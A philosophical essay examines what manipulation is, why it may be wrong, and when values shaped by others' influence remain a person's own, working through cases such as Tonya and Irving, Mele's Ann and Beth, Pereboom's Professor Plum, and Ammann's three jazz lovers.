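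If manipulation requires an intention and software has none, then software can only be a tool. Jongepier and Klenk explain that on this view the technology may make a human manipulator more effective, but cannot turn an innocent act into manipulation. This seems right when a campaign uses an algorithm to spread a lie more widely, but it fits badly when the algorithm has found a tactic that no human had in mind. Dropping the requirement altogether creates another problem, because an influence could then be manipulative by accident. Klenk notes that the hidden-influence view seems to allow this, and he thinks it shouldn't.

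Several philosophers have looked for a position in between. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors allow that machines can manipulate in a looser sense than people do, while Sven Nyholm prefers to say that machines exert "manipulation-like" influence. The app's users feel guilty whichever description we choose, but the choice may affect whom they can blame. The encyclopedia entry mentions another possibility, that an algorithm is manipulative when its designers didn't take enough care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This puts the responsibility on people who could have acted differently, but it requires a prior view of which ways of influencing people are manipulative.

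Klenk's account supplies one. It requires only an aim and a lack of concern for whether the method reveals reasons, not a wish to deceive or harm anybody. It is debatable whether an algorithm has aims, but the company that runs this one wants people to come back. The lack of concern is easier to establish than it would be in a person, because one can look at what the algorithm selects for. If it scores notifications only by how many users return, it would keep a guilt-inducing message whether or not the message gave anyone a reason to open the app.

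## Why manipulation is wrong, and whether it always is

When an app's users call its notifications manipulative, they are usually complaining, which raises the question of what exactly is wrong with the notifications. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence avoids the question, but few philosophers define it that way. Allen Wood objects that a moral argument should point to facts that give us reasons to condemn something, and a word that already contains the condemnation can't do that. Under that definition, the users would have to show that the notifications were wrong before calling them manipulative.

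### How strong the objection is

Suppose the police catch a bomber who plans to stay silent until his bomb goes off in the city. An interrogator tricks him into revealing where it is, and nobody dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation uses a similar case to distinguish several views of how wrong manipulation is.

If manipulation is always wrong on balance, whatever the consequences, the interrogator should have let the bomb explode. Kant took a similarly absolute view of lying, and few people find either view attractive.

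A weaker view is that manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. The lives in the city easily outweigh the trick, but if the interrogator could have learned the location just as quickly by talking honestly, he should have done that.

Another view is that manipulation is only presumptively (*prima facie*) wrong, and that some situations cancel the presumption altogether. If the bomber's case is one of them, the interrogator has no moral reason to prefer the honest method, even when it would work equally well. The two weaker views therefore agree that his manipulation was permissible and disagree only about whether he should have looked for another way.

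Marcia Baron has defended a combination of the two. In some settings, the presumption against manipulation doesn't apply. A footballer who feints left does nothing wrong, and neither does a playwright who makes the audience cry. In other settings, manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs the presumption against it.

The bomber is an awkward test because his wickedness may help to excuse the trick. A more revealing case from the same encyclopedia entry is that of Tonya, who has decided, freely and after much thought, to leave an abusive partner. Some weeks later she is tempted to go back. Suppose that Irving reminds her why she left, and it doesn't help. He then tries to make her feel guilty. Her sister drove through the night to fetch her, and he talks as if going back would break the sister's heart, which he knows is an exaggeration. Tonya then decides not to go back.

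Most people would probably say that Irving did the right thing on balance. Many would add that it would have been better to find an honest way of helping her. A theory of why manipulation is wrong should explain both judgements or give a reason to abandon one of them.

### Harm

Manipulators often harm their targets. In a relationship, manipulation can lead to subordination and abuse. In business it can draw people into exploitative contracts, and in politics it can weaken democratic institutions.

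Irving's manipulation benefits Tonya, though. If manipulation were wrong only because it harms the target, there would be no objection to what he does, or to any other manipulation that benefits its target. Hardly anyone defends this view. Harm seems to make manipulation worse, but something else must explain the objection to well-meant cases.

A less direct appeal to welfare does a little better. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. The Kantian reason is that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The other is that it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are directly at stake, which is bad for welfare if people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do. A general rule against manipulation could therefore be wise even though some manipulation helps. But Tonya made the decision herself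 and Irving is trying to get her to keep to it, so he isn't replacing her view of her life with his own.

### Autonomy

The most familiar explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it undermines autonomy. This is why medical ethicists commonly think manipulation makes consent invalid. The explanation also shows why a benefit to the target may not excuse manipulation, since a person can be better off and still have lost some control over her life.

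Tonya's case is difficult for this explanation, because Irving seems to be supporting her autonomous choice. A defender could say that manipulation which supports autonomy isn't wrong at all, but that gives up the second judgement, that an honest way would have been better. Or the defender could say that Irving reduces Tonya's autonomy that evening but increases it over her life as a whole. The loss that evening would explain why an honest way would have been better, and the long-term gain would explain why he was right to go ahead. Some philosophers will reject this second reply, because they think it is wrong to undermine a person's autonomy even to give her more of it later.

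The trade also assumes that Tonya loses some autonomy that evening. Sarah Buss argued in an influential 2005 paper that manipulation typically doesn't take away a person's autonomy, and that when we have a duty not to manipulate or deceive one another, it has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Her argument has two parts.

The first is that manipulators leave their targets able to choose, and usually rely on them to do so. Irving hasn't locked the door, so he needs Tonya to decide to stay away.

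Whether this is enough for autonomy depends on what the word means. In *Value of Autonomy*, Darwall separates four senses. A person has agential autonomy if her behaviour is a genuine action of hers, and rational autonomy if she acts on what she believes to be the weightiest reasons. She has personal autonomy if her most cherished values determine what she does, and moral autonomy if she chooses in accord with her own moral convictions. Tonya apparently keeps all four. Her decision is a genuine action, based on what now seems to her the strongest reason, and it still fits her values and convictions. If Irving had instead nagged her until she gave in against her better judgement, she would have lost rational autonomy. Trickery can leave it intact because the trick changes what she believes about her reasons, and Darwall's definition requires only that she act on those beliefs.

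Buss's critics can answer with a more demanding idea of autonomy, in which false beliefs and pressure reduce autonomy even when they don't amount to coercion. Someone who wants to get to Leeds and believes a liar about the trains still has her own values and can still reason, but she is less able to achieve what she has chosen. This can reasonably be called a loss of autonomy, and most malicious manipulation causes it. Irving's manipulation does not obviously do so, since his exaggeration makes Tonya more likely to achieve what she has chosen.

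Buss also argues that an autonomous person would have no good reason to reject all manipulation. She points out that manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life and are often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is falling in love, when two people hide their worst habits, time their replies and try to seem a little mysterious. Few of us would want a courtship that relied only on argument.

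Work on seduction divides along the same lines. Tillman, in *Ethical Seduction*, holds that seduction is in itself neither good nor bad, and notes that people sometimes want others to sweep them off their feet. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* argues, partly on grounds of autonomy, that some seduction is always prima facie immoral, even when it involves no force, fraud or exploitation of anyone's desperation. The two positions are compatible if they concern different seductions, but we still need to know what distinguishes the bad ones from the rest.

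A defender of autonomy could answer that manipulation is wrongful only if an autonomous person would not agree to it. This deals with romance but creates a problem in Irving's case. Tonya, on the day she left, might well have agreed to a little exaggeration if it was necessary, and then the defender again cannot explain why honesty would have been better.

### Operating a person

Another explanation is that manipulation is wrong because of how the manipulator treats the target, whatever happens to her autonomy. Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal ..." A bad reason will do as well as a good one if it moves the person. Irving mentions the sister because it works, and he might try something else if it didn't.

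This fits Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means. According to Thomas Hill, Kant's discussion of respect also contains the idea that we should reason with others rather than use nonrational techniques on them. But Kant had a very intellectual picture of rational agency. If respecting Tonya meant appealing only to her intellect, Irving would have to hide that he was frightened for her, and nobody thinks friends should talk to each other that way.

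The comparison with a machine is also slightly inaccurate, because a guilt trip works only on someone who loves her sister and thinks about what she owes her. Massimo Renzo, whose definition of manipulation requires the target to keep reasoning, explains the wrong by saying that the target's practical agency is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself." Tonya weighs her reasons as carefully as ever, but Irving has arranged matters so that she reaches the decision he wants, for a reason that isn't as good as it looks. For Kant, the capacity to reason and choose is what deserves respect in a person, and Irving uses that capacity in Tonya to get what he wants.

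One might reply that Irving uses it for her purposes, not his own. Renzo answers that Irving has made her success his end and is imposing that end on her. He cares about her happiness, but he does not treat her as free to decide whether or how to pursue it.

This explains the second judgement about Irving better than harm or autonomy does. It is less convincing if we suppose that Tonya, in the week she left, told Irving to use any trick he liked to stop her from going back. He would then be imposing an end that she gave him, and the objection to his behaviour seems much weaker. Renzo could say that she is entitled to change her mind, and that Irving should respond to what she wants now. That is a fair point if she really has changed her mind, but a much weaker one if she is only having a bad evening.

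Her request would also matter because the two are friends. Patricia Greenspan has suggested that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved, and that these terms vary from one relationship to another. She thinks autonomy is less central to small personal relationships than to other dealings, though it still sets limits on them. A caseworker who exaggerated the sister's distress would probably be breaking a professional duty, while a friend might have more latitude. But friendship also gives people opportunities to manipulate each other. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle observes that people who would never steal from or assault one another often manipulate their friends and families.

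Baron looks instead at the manipulator's character. She thinks manipulativeness is the vice of influencing others too much, and the opposite vice is influencing them too little, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home. On this view, Irving would also have been open to criticism if he had made no attempt to influence Tonya. But we can't tell from this view how much influence is too much, which is what we wanted guidance on.

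### Mistakes

Noggle's 2025 book offers a simpler explanation. If manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes, then manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad.

Tonya's excessive guilt is a mistake, so it counts against what Irving did. Going back would have been a far bigger mistake by her own standards, so preventing it outweighs causing the smaller one. An honest conversation would have been better still, because it would have prevented the big mistake without causing the small one.

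But people often feel violated when they discover that someone has manipulated them, and they don't usually feel this way about their mistakes. If Irving sincerely misremembers what the sister said, Tonya may end up with the same excessive guilt, but she has much less to complain about. Noggle can add that causing a mistake on purpose is worse. But then at least part of the wrong lies in how Irving treats Tonya, which brings Noggle's explanation closer to Renzo's.

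Failed manipulation raises a related problem. Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* describes manipulation as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. If Tonya sees through Irving, she makes no mistake, yet she may still resent the attempt. The natural reply is that trying to cause something bad is itself objectionable, as with attempted theft. This seems right, though it again locates the wrong mainly in the manipulator's aim. Cohen has also questioned whether mistakes are bad in the right way to explain a moral wrong. Someone who gets a sum wrong, for example, makes a mistake but wrongs nobody.

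### Other rights

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that all these explanations misidentify what makes manipulation wrong. On her Reductive View, manipulation is never wrong in itself. When it is wrong, it is because the manipulator has infringed some other right of the target's. In a passage that Soziopolis reproduces, she says the wrong is connected to autonomy only in that rights against interference are called "autonomy rights". These are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

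Part of her evidence comes from negotiation, legal advocacy and games, where manipulation may be permissible. A buyer who feigns indifference to a house is trying to mislead the seller, and many people see nothing wrong with it. A defender of the Reductive View can explain this by saying that the seller has no right to know how keen the buyer is.

*Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert, objects that the morality of such tactics is itself in dispute, so her intuitions about the tactics will not persuade anyone who already doubts those intuitions. It also argues that the more important question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. Someone could accept that wrongful manipulation always infringes a right and still want to know whether we should presume that manipulating people is wrong.

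To apply Gibert's view to Tonya, we have to find a right that Irving infringed. If he read her messages to find out when she was weakest, he infringed her right to privacy. If he lied, he might have infringed a right not to be lied to. But if he said nothing false and kept bringing up the sister's long drive until the guilt became overwhelming, it is hard to name a right he infringed, except a right not to be manipulated. Relying on that right would leave the view unable to explain why manipulation is wrong. Gibert could accept that Irving did nothing wrong and say only that honesty would have been better for the friendship.

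The same difficulty is more serious in cruel cases. If a parent keeps an adult daughter at home for years with true but relentless remarks about loneliness, most of us would call that wrong. Defenders of the Reductive View must identify a right that the parent violates, and must have some reason to believe in that right other than the need to explain the case. Renzo criticises Gibert in a separate 2025 paper. On Renzo's own account, even after we had listed every lie and every breach of privacy, we could still object to how the manipulator uses the target's reasoning.

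### Harmless manipulation

These philosophers mostly discuss manipulation that somebody might complain about. Cohen thinks this gives a distorted picture, and that manipulation is "not even typically bad".

Cohen's book begins with an ordinary morning in which, by his count, you manipulate four people, including yourself, before leaving the building. You have set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry yourself out of bed. Your small daughter refuses to take off her pyjamas, so you tell her that if she can dress faster than you, she is truly grown up. You are now late to meet a colleague who is quick to feel slighted, so you send a message that makes the delay sound a bit more dramatic than it was. On the stairs you give your grumpy landlord a big smile because you need to stay on his good side.

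*How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* develops the argument in two steps. It first goes through the features that might make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy, and argues that none of them is present in every case. It concludes that manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong. It then argues that manipulation is not bad in some weaker way either, because too much of a good human life depends on it. Manipulation works as a "social lubricant" that calms people who are too anxious to talk and helps them to cooperate when arguing with them would fail or make things worse. For example, telling a shy guest that he has no good reason to be shy is rational, but it will probably end the conversation.

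Cohen (2025) argues in *On Manipulation in Politics* that politics needs manipulation too, because leaders have to mobilise supporters, negotiate with rivals and keep a society stable, and they can't do all this by deliberation. He also argues that manipulation can serve deliberation itself. Citizens who have no motive to take in political information will not be persuaded by good arguments, so somebody may first have to get their attention by other means. If he is right, even a realistic political utopia would contain some manipulation.

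The first step has a gap if it shows only that no single feature is present in every manipulation. Every manipulation might still involve at least one of these features, such as deception or exploitation, and so be wrong to some degree, though for different reasons in different cases. To close the gap, Cohen needs examples of manipulation with none of these features. The race to get dressed may be one, and putting the shy guest at ease looks like another.

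A critic can answer that these cases are hardly manipulation, since few people would call a smile on the stairs manipulative. Cohen's concept is broad, so some of the disagreement is about what the word means. Even if we adopt his usage, we still have to ask why the wrongful cases are wrong.

Contrary to Cohen's second step, the fact that we can't do without manipulation doesn't show that it isn't bad. We also need surgery, and every operation still involves a wound that counts against it. One test is whether we would prefer a substitute that worked just as well without the wound or the manipulation. Any patient would take a pill that made the operation unnecessary, and most of us would prefer that Irving had found the right honest words for Tonya. But it would be odd to wish that the daughter had got dressed after a sober talk about punctuality, or that a courtship had gone the same way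 without any charm. Cohen's argument is strongest in these cases, because the substitute would lose something good.

This fits Baron's view that the presumption against manipulation sometimes lapses entirely. How far it also supports Cohen depends on how often the presumption lapses, which depends on how many cases like the smiles and races we count as manipulation. The presumption seems sound for the things people ordinarily complain of as manipulation.

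### Whether future values should count

Tonya's story could continue in two ways. In one, the guilt fades by autumn and she lives much as she would have after an honest talk. In the other, Irving keeps making her feel guilty for a year, until she sees any wish for a partner as disloyal to the people who looked after her. She might have come to value married life again, but now she probably never will.

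The second version is surely worse, but none of these explanations involves the values she can no longer reach. A harm theorist can object to the loss of those values only if it leaves her worse off, and she may be content. Noggle can call her belief about disloyalty a mistake, but that is an objection to the mistake, not to the lost possibilities. Renzo is concerned with whose ends her reasoning serves, and Gibert would first need to show that she has a right to those possibilities.

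Of the explanations for why manipulation is wrong, the one based on autonomy comes closest to a concern with the range of a person's future values. The encyclopedia entry gives the hypothetical example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class, which later gives her new careers to choose from and makes her better at examining herself. A defender of autonomy can count both as gains, and being better at self-examination makes her values easier to revise. But someone can be very good at self-examination and still have few other ways of life available.

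The narrowing of a person's future values does not explain why manipulation is wrong, because each can occur without the other. Irving manipulated Tonya when he nagged her onto the plane, but this did not narrow the range of values she could later hold. Her range did narrow when he persuaded her to join a closed religious community, though he used only honest argument. Narrowing could still make a manipulation worse, as harm does. But if losing those possibilities is bad for Tonya, it is presumably also bad in the religious community case, where there was no manipulation.

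## When a changed value is still a person's own

Suppose again that a year of Irving's company has led Tonya to put family first, and that she is glad of it. Even someone who thinks Irving manipulated her can ask whether this value is now her own. People do make values and interests their own after acquiring them through bad influence. A boy whose parents bullied him into piano lessons may grow up to love the piano, and few would say that the love isn't really his.

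### Approving of a value

The simplest test is whether Tonya approves of having the value. The idea comes from work on free will by Frankfurt (1971), who observed in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* that people have desires about their own desires. For example, a man may want his desire to concentrate on his work to win out over his other desires. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition, a desire about which desire moves you to act.

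Frankfurt illustrated this with three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The first hates his addiction and fights it, and when he gives in, he can sensibly say that the force moving him is not his own. The second doesn't care which of his desires wins. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it ever faded. Frankfurt held that this willing addict takes the drug freely, even though he couldn't have done otherwise, because he has made the desire his own.

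Gerald Dworkin applied a similar idea to autonomy. He argued in his early work that people are autonomous if they identify with their motives on reflection and have "procedural independence", meaning that nobody has manipulated or deceived them in a way that spoils the reflection. On either view, Tonya's attachment to her family looks like her own if she thinks it over and approves of it.

But it is unclear why her approval should have this authority. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) pointed out that a second-order volition is just another desire, and a person might be as indifferent to it as the second addict is to his cravings. If Tonya's approval counts only when she also approves of approving, she needs an endless series of further approvals. If it counts without further approval, we need to know why the original desire couldn't count without approval too.

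Frankfurt anticipated this regress and replied that someone who commits himself decisively to a desire settles all questions about his higher-order desires. Watson thought it arbitrary to stop there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to "satisfaction", an absence of restlessness or resistance. This ends the regress, since an absence of resistance is not another attitude that needs approval. But it also makes the test easy to pass, because a skilled manipulator can produce contentment.

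Watson preferred to start from values. He defined a person's values as the principles and ends they would give, in a calm and honest moment, as their account of a good life. A woman raised to believe that divorce is wicked may shrink from it long after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. Her aversion isn't one of her values in Watson's sense. He added that people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of others they keep.

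Approval may not be necessary either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral and political autonomy notes that people have many authentic traits they don't fully approve of. A man's competitiveness can be his own even if he wishes he cared less about winning.

The other standard objection is that a brainwasher can install the approval along with the value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) adds that a brainwasher could even make the victim's approvals highly responsive to reasons. Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence would exclude such cases, but only if we can already tell which influences spoil a person's reflection.

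Frankfurt accepted the consequence, at least for moral responsibility. He wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits well with the rest of his mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). In his 1971 paper, Frankfurt had already imagined a willing addict whom somebody else had deliberately addicted. He held that both the addict and the person who addicted him could be fully responsible for the drug-taking, and compared them to two people who each flick a switch for the same light at the same moment.

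### Ann and Beth

The best-known case against this position comes from Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. In it, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys nearly all of it. She became this devoted through her own efforts. Beth is just as talented, but she values many things above philosophy and has thought carefully about why. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same ranking of values overnight and erase whatever competes with it. Neither woman knows this has happened. Beth now works as hard as Ann does and approves of her life when she reflects on it.

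Most people want to say that Ann's devotion is her own and that Beth's isn't. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, argues that the difference must lie in their pasts, since they need not differ in any relevant way now. Some philosophers reply that Beth must have lost the ability to examine her new values critically. Weimer answers that the brainwashers could leave this ability intact. They need only make the new values so central that Beth uses them to judge everything else. Watson's remark helps to explain why this works, since the brainwashers have removed the values that might have led Beth to reject the new ones.

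Mele asked whether Beth could give the new values up. He defines a person as *practically unable to shed* a value during some period if their psychology keeps them from bringing about the conditions that would let them give it up, and those conditions won't arise in any other way. A devoted father is probably in this position. He can't stop caring about his children by deciding to, and nothing else is about to make him stop.

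Since his love for them is presumably his own, being unable to shed a value can't be enough to make it alien. Mele therefore added a condition about how the person acquired the value. Roughly, a person is compelled to have a value if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacities for assessing and revising their values, and they are practically unable to shed it as a result. He made exceptions for people who arranged the bypassing themselves and for people who already had attitudes that would support the new value. If Beth had always half wished to be like Ann, the dean's behaviour would be just as outrageous, but she might no longer be compelled under Mele's definition.

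In his recent work on moral responsibility, Mele relies on cases of overnight reversal, such as an exceptionally kind woman who wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. He holds that a person is not responsible for doing something if three things are true. The person's long-standing values, for which they were responsible, ruled out even wanting to do it. Manipulators then suddenly reversed those values without the person's consent. Afterwards the person either couldn't refrain from doing it, or could refrain only because of values that the manipulators also gave them.

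This is a negative condition, because it requires only that a person *lack* a history of this kind. Mele doesn't require a good history because of Athena, an imaginary being who comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and the power to drop any of them. If she is possible, she could be responsible for her first action despite having no past.

A negative condition also suits childhood. Copp (2007) points out in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values* that without the influence of culture, family and friends, we might have had no values at all. A small child has no settled values for an upbringing to reverse. But for the same reason, Mele's condition gives no objection to parents who raise a child never to question anything.

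Matthew Talbert argues in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* that how a person acquired their values is largely irrelevant to whether they are responsible for acting on them. This is plausible from the victim's point of view. If the overnight killer comes after you, she means it, and you have good reason to resent her. But one can agree with Talbert about blame and still think that the killer's values are not her own. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Manipulated Agents* suggests that Frankfurt could think so too, by saying that she doesn't really identify with her desires because she is not herself that day. That would give the intuitive answer, but only by making identification depend on her past.

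### Learning how the value arose

John Christman tried to combine history with the person's own judgement. In his 1991 account, a value is your own if you accepted the way it developed, or would have accepted it if you had paid attention, provided that your acceptance didn't come from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. He later moved the test to the present. In this version, a value is your own if you would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it at length, with an accurate account of how you came to have it. Feeling alienated means wanting to disown the value, not just finding it less than ideal, so the man who wishes he were less competitive can pass the test.

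Suppose Irving confesses to Tonya that he spent the year manipulating her. She might be horrified and find that her wish to live near her family now feels like something he put there. Or she might be furious with him but still want to live near them, because she has got to know her nieces and thinks they matter more than the job did. In the second case, Christman could say that the value is hers and that Irving still wronged her. An account on which any manipulation prevents the resulting value from being a person's own could not allow for this.

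The test works less well for Beth. Weimer objects that a person's response to their own history depends on the mind they have now, and the brainwashers shaped Beth's mind on the dean's orders. When she learns what he did, she may approve. Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, requires that endorsement not happen in conditions that effectively prevent reflection, but the brainwashers don't need to prevent reflection to get her approval. He could also require that the reflection be free of the influence under review. Beth would then have to judge her devotion to philosophy without using any of the values the brainwashers gave her, and it is hard to say who would be judging.

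The test may also be too strict. Imagine a woman who learns from an old diary that she became a vegetarian only to impress a boyfriend she now despises. She might feel so embarrassed that she wants to disown her vegetarianism, even though she has since found excellent reasons for it. Christman can answer that if she reflected for longer, her embarrassment would pass and the reasons would remain. But then the result depends on how much we idealise her reflection, and it is hard to say how much we should.

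### Professor Plum

Mele and Christman both distinguish histories that leave a person's values their own from histories that don't. Derk Pereboom uses a sequence of four cases to challenge any such distinction. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He endorses his motive, can respond to reasons, and does not act from an irresistible urge.

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly, and push it towards selfish reasoning just before he decides.
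2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly most of the time, and have since left him alone.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to prevent it.
4. Plum grew up normally, in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum doesn't deserve blame in the fourth case either. The argument is meant to refute compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes determine all of it.

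Compatibilists have replied in two ways. The hard-line reply, which Michael McKenna defends, is to deny that Plum is clearly free of responsibility even in the first case. Plum meets the conditions that ordinary responsible people meet, so we could just as well start from the fourth case and reason backwards. This reply is consistent, but many people find it very hard to accept for a man whose brain is under remote control.

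Soft-line replies look for a difference that matters somewhere in the sequence. Mele's condition about reversed values doesn't distinguish the second case from the fourth, because Plum had no earlier values to reverse. Garnett argues in *Freedom and Indoctrination* that a kind of freedom he calls social autonomy explains what goes wrong both in ordinary indoctrination and in these more fanciful cases. A difference of this sort could separate the cases in which other people shape Plum from the one in which nobody does. Pereboom can answer by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by accident and has the same effects, since Plum hardly seems more blameworthy if nobody built the machine.

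The difficulty remains even if we reject determinism. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* points out that similar cases arise in worlds where earlier causes leave more than one choice open. A manipulator in such a world can decide which options you take seriously, even though he can't guarantee what you will choose.

The third case matters most for the ownership of values because it resembles how everyone grows up. If family training were enough to make a value alien, hardly anybody would have values of their own. Someone who agrees with Pereboom that nobody ultimately deserves blame will still want to distinguish Ann from Beth. Ann didn't create herself from nothing, so to draw that distinction we should look at what people who already have some values can contribute to a change in them.

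### Choosing to change

Some people seek a change in their values themselves. L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* is about choices whose results we can't properly imagine in advance and which also alter what we care about. Her main examples are having a first child and, as a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. All your friends who have become vampires say it is wonderful and that you can't understand it until you try it, but they are judging it by the values they have as vampires. Paul thinks people can't make such choices in the usual way, by estimating how much they would value each outcome, but can choose according to whether they want to find out who they would become.

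This is awkward for any account on which approving of a value makes it one's own. Approval given in advance is uninformed, and approval given afterwards has the same weakness as Tonya's thanks to Irving. Paul's suggestion gives people a reason to go ahead, but it treats their new values as something that happens to them after they choose.

In her 2018 book *Aspiration*, Agnes Callard describes an aspirant as someone trying to acquire a value that she can so far grasp only dimly. A student is an aspirant if she takes a music class because she suspects there is something in classical music that she can't yet hear, but not if she takes it only for an easy grade. Callard calls the aspirant's reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate a value she doesn't fully have.

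These reasons are meant to solve an old puzzle about self-creation. If my new value follows from my old ones, I haven't really changed, and if it doesn't, I seem to have had no reason to adopt it. Callard answers that the aspirant sees her present grasp of music as defective and judges it by the standard of the listener she is trying to become. The change is her own work because she spends months correcting herself by that standard. This account fits slow changes much better than the idea of a single leap does. But it leaves out values that people pick up without trying, and sincere aspiration can also lead someone into a sect.

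Another approach is to ask who is entitled to decide. Farbod Akhlaghi argued in 2023 that we have a moral right to "revelatory autonomy", a right to decide for ourselves to find out who we will become by making a transformative choice. According to Silver's *Don't Tell Me to Change* (2026), Akhlaghi bases this right on the value of having some authorship over oneself, not on the value of the choice or its results. If Irving uses guilt to keep Tonya from moving abroad, he presumably infringes her right, even if she would have hated the place. A serious enough reason could still outweigh that right.

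Silver accepts the right but thinks Akhlaghi's wording makes it sound too passive, as if people were entitled only to information about themselves. He also notes that Akhlaghi considers only people who want to make the change. Silver argues for a matching right *not* to be transformed. In his example, Samuel, who is seventeen, has enough credits to start university a year early. His parents may insist that he go to school, but Silver thinks they would wrong him by making him skip his last year, even if he would end up happier. Silver thinks this would be wrong even if Samuel had no plans for them to disrupt.

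Silver bases this second right on the autonomous choices that have already made a person who they are. He accepts that someone who has only just become autonomous therefore has less to affirm and less protection. This is uncomfortable for teenagers, whose values others are often especially keen to shape.

A sceptic might say that an ordinary right to run one's own life already covers these cases. A more serious limitation is that both rights protect only decisions. If Irving changes Tonya's values a little at a time, she may never face a choice that he could interfere with. People who freely choose to go to a sect's first meeting have also exercised Akhlaghi's right, whatever the sect then does to them.

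### Three jazz lovers

Nora Ammann researches AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human aims and values. Like the workshop abstract mentioned earlier, her *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* warns against both causing illegitimate value changes and blocking legitimate ones. Her proposed criterion covers the whole process of change, which is legitimate to the degree that the person directs it and remains able to slow, stop or redirect it.

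Her examples are three people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel is so bored at a concert that he sleeps through parts of it, but he suspects his friend hears something he is missing. He listens attentively for several weeks, goes to more concerts, and gradually comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what to show someone next, begins serving them videos about it. A few weeks later they are obsessed, reading books about jazz and going to concerts.

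Daniel is an aspirant in Callard's sense, and he could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods undermined her control over everything that followed. Ammann counts Daniel's change as largely legitimate and Elsa's as largely illegitimate. Since all three acquire the same value, the difference in legitimacy can't depend on whether loving jazz is good or bad.

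Finley's case falls in between. They didn't set out to learn about jazz, the company behind the recommender mainly wanted revenue, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. But nobody drugged them or shut them in, and they could presumably have stopped watching.

Finley could have stopped, but may never have noticed that there was anything to stop. Weimer makes a related argument that, to control the values they already have, people need to be able to recognise when a value calls for reconsideration and to act on that judgement. A button that turns off recommendations gives Finley only the second ability. Course correction means little unless people also have some chance of noticing how their values are changing.

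Finley would probably still pass Christman's test. If they learned exactly how the recommender worked, they might not mind and might keep listening to jazz. Yet the recommender may have been manipulative on Klenk's account, if its makers cared only about viewing time and not about whether the videos gave Finley any reason to like jazz. A value can therefore be a person's own even if manipulation helped produce it.

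Ammann presents her criterion as a starting point that still needs testing against parenting and education. Children direct very little of their early development, so the criterion would have to depend mainly on whether they can later revise the values they formed.

### Binding oneself

Self-binding is a harder test for Ammann because it separates the two parts of her criterion. A person can direct a change entirely and then lose the power to correct it. In one of Mele's examples, an addiction specialist named Alice decides after careful thought to become a heroin addict so that she can study the experience from within. She succeeds. Later she judges the experiment too dangerous and tries to end it, but she can't get rid of the craving.

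Mele concluded that Alice developed the desire autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously. This seems right, and it shows that an autonomous origin isn't enough for a desire to remain a person's own. Weimer adds the example of a researcher who has the willpower and access to treatment programmes to quit, but whose addiction keeps her from ever thinking clearly about whether she should. He considers her as stuck as Alice.

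Alice bound one of her own desires with no end date, but not all self-binding is like this. A drinker who checks into a locked clinic for a month has limited what he can do, but he can still change his mind about drink, and he regains his freedom when the month ends. The Tonya who told Irving to use any trick to keep her from returning to an abusive partner was also trying to protect a judgement she had already made.

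One reader of Ammann's proposal objected that some good changes may not allow correction halfway, just as a person crossing a hanging bridge may not be able to stop safely in the middle. If people would approve of the crossing both before and after it, the lack of a stopping point seems a weak complaint. Ammann concedes that her criterion will sometimes rule out changes that would have been good. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process let each person back out. She accepts this because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks something much worse.

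She could also concede that a month without the power to turn back reduces legitimacy, and still keep the criterion. Legitimacy comes in degrees, so the reduction might be only slight if the power really returns afterwards. It does after the month in the clinic, but not in Alice's experiment.

### Values that stay fixed

Others object that Ammann is too permissive, because a person's deepest values should never change. Suppose Tonya cares about justice above all. Judged by that value, a future in which she no longer cares about justice is worse, so she has reason to avoid any process that might lead there, even one she directs herself. On this view, people should work out their deepest values, protect them, and change only their views about how to pursue them.

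This assumes that Tonya can tell which of her values are the deepest and that she has understood them correctly. Few people separate their ends from their means so clearly. She may also suspect that her idea of justice is incomplete, much as Daniel suspected he was missing something in jazz. In that case, protecting her present idea could keep her from what she cares about. Even if the argument gives Tonya a reason to guard her values, it doesn't entitle Irving to guard them for her. If he did, he might prevent a change she would have made for good reasons.

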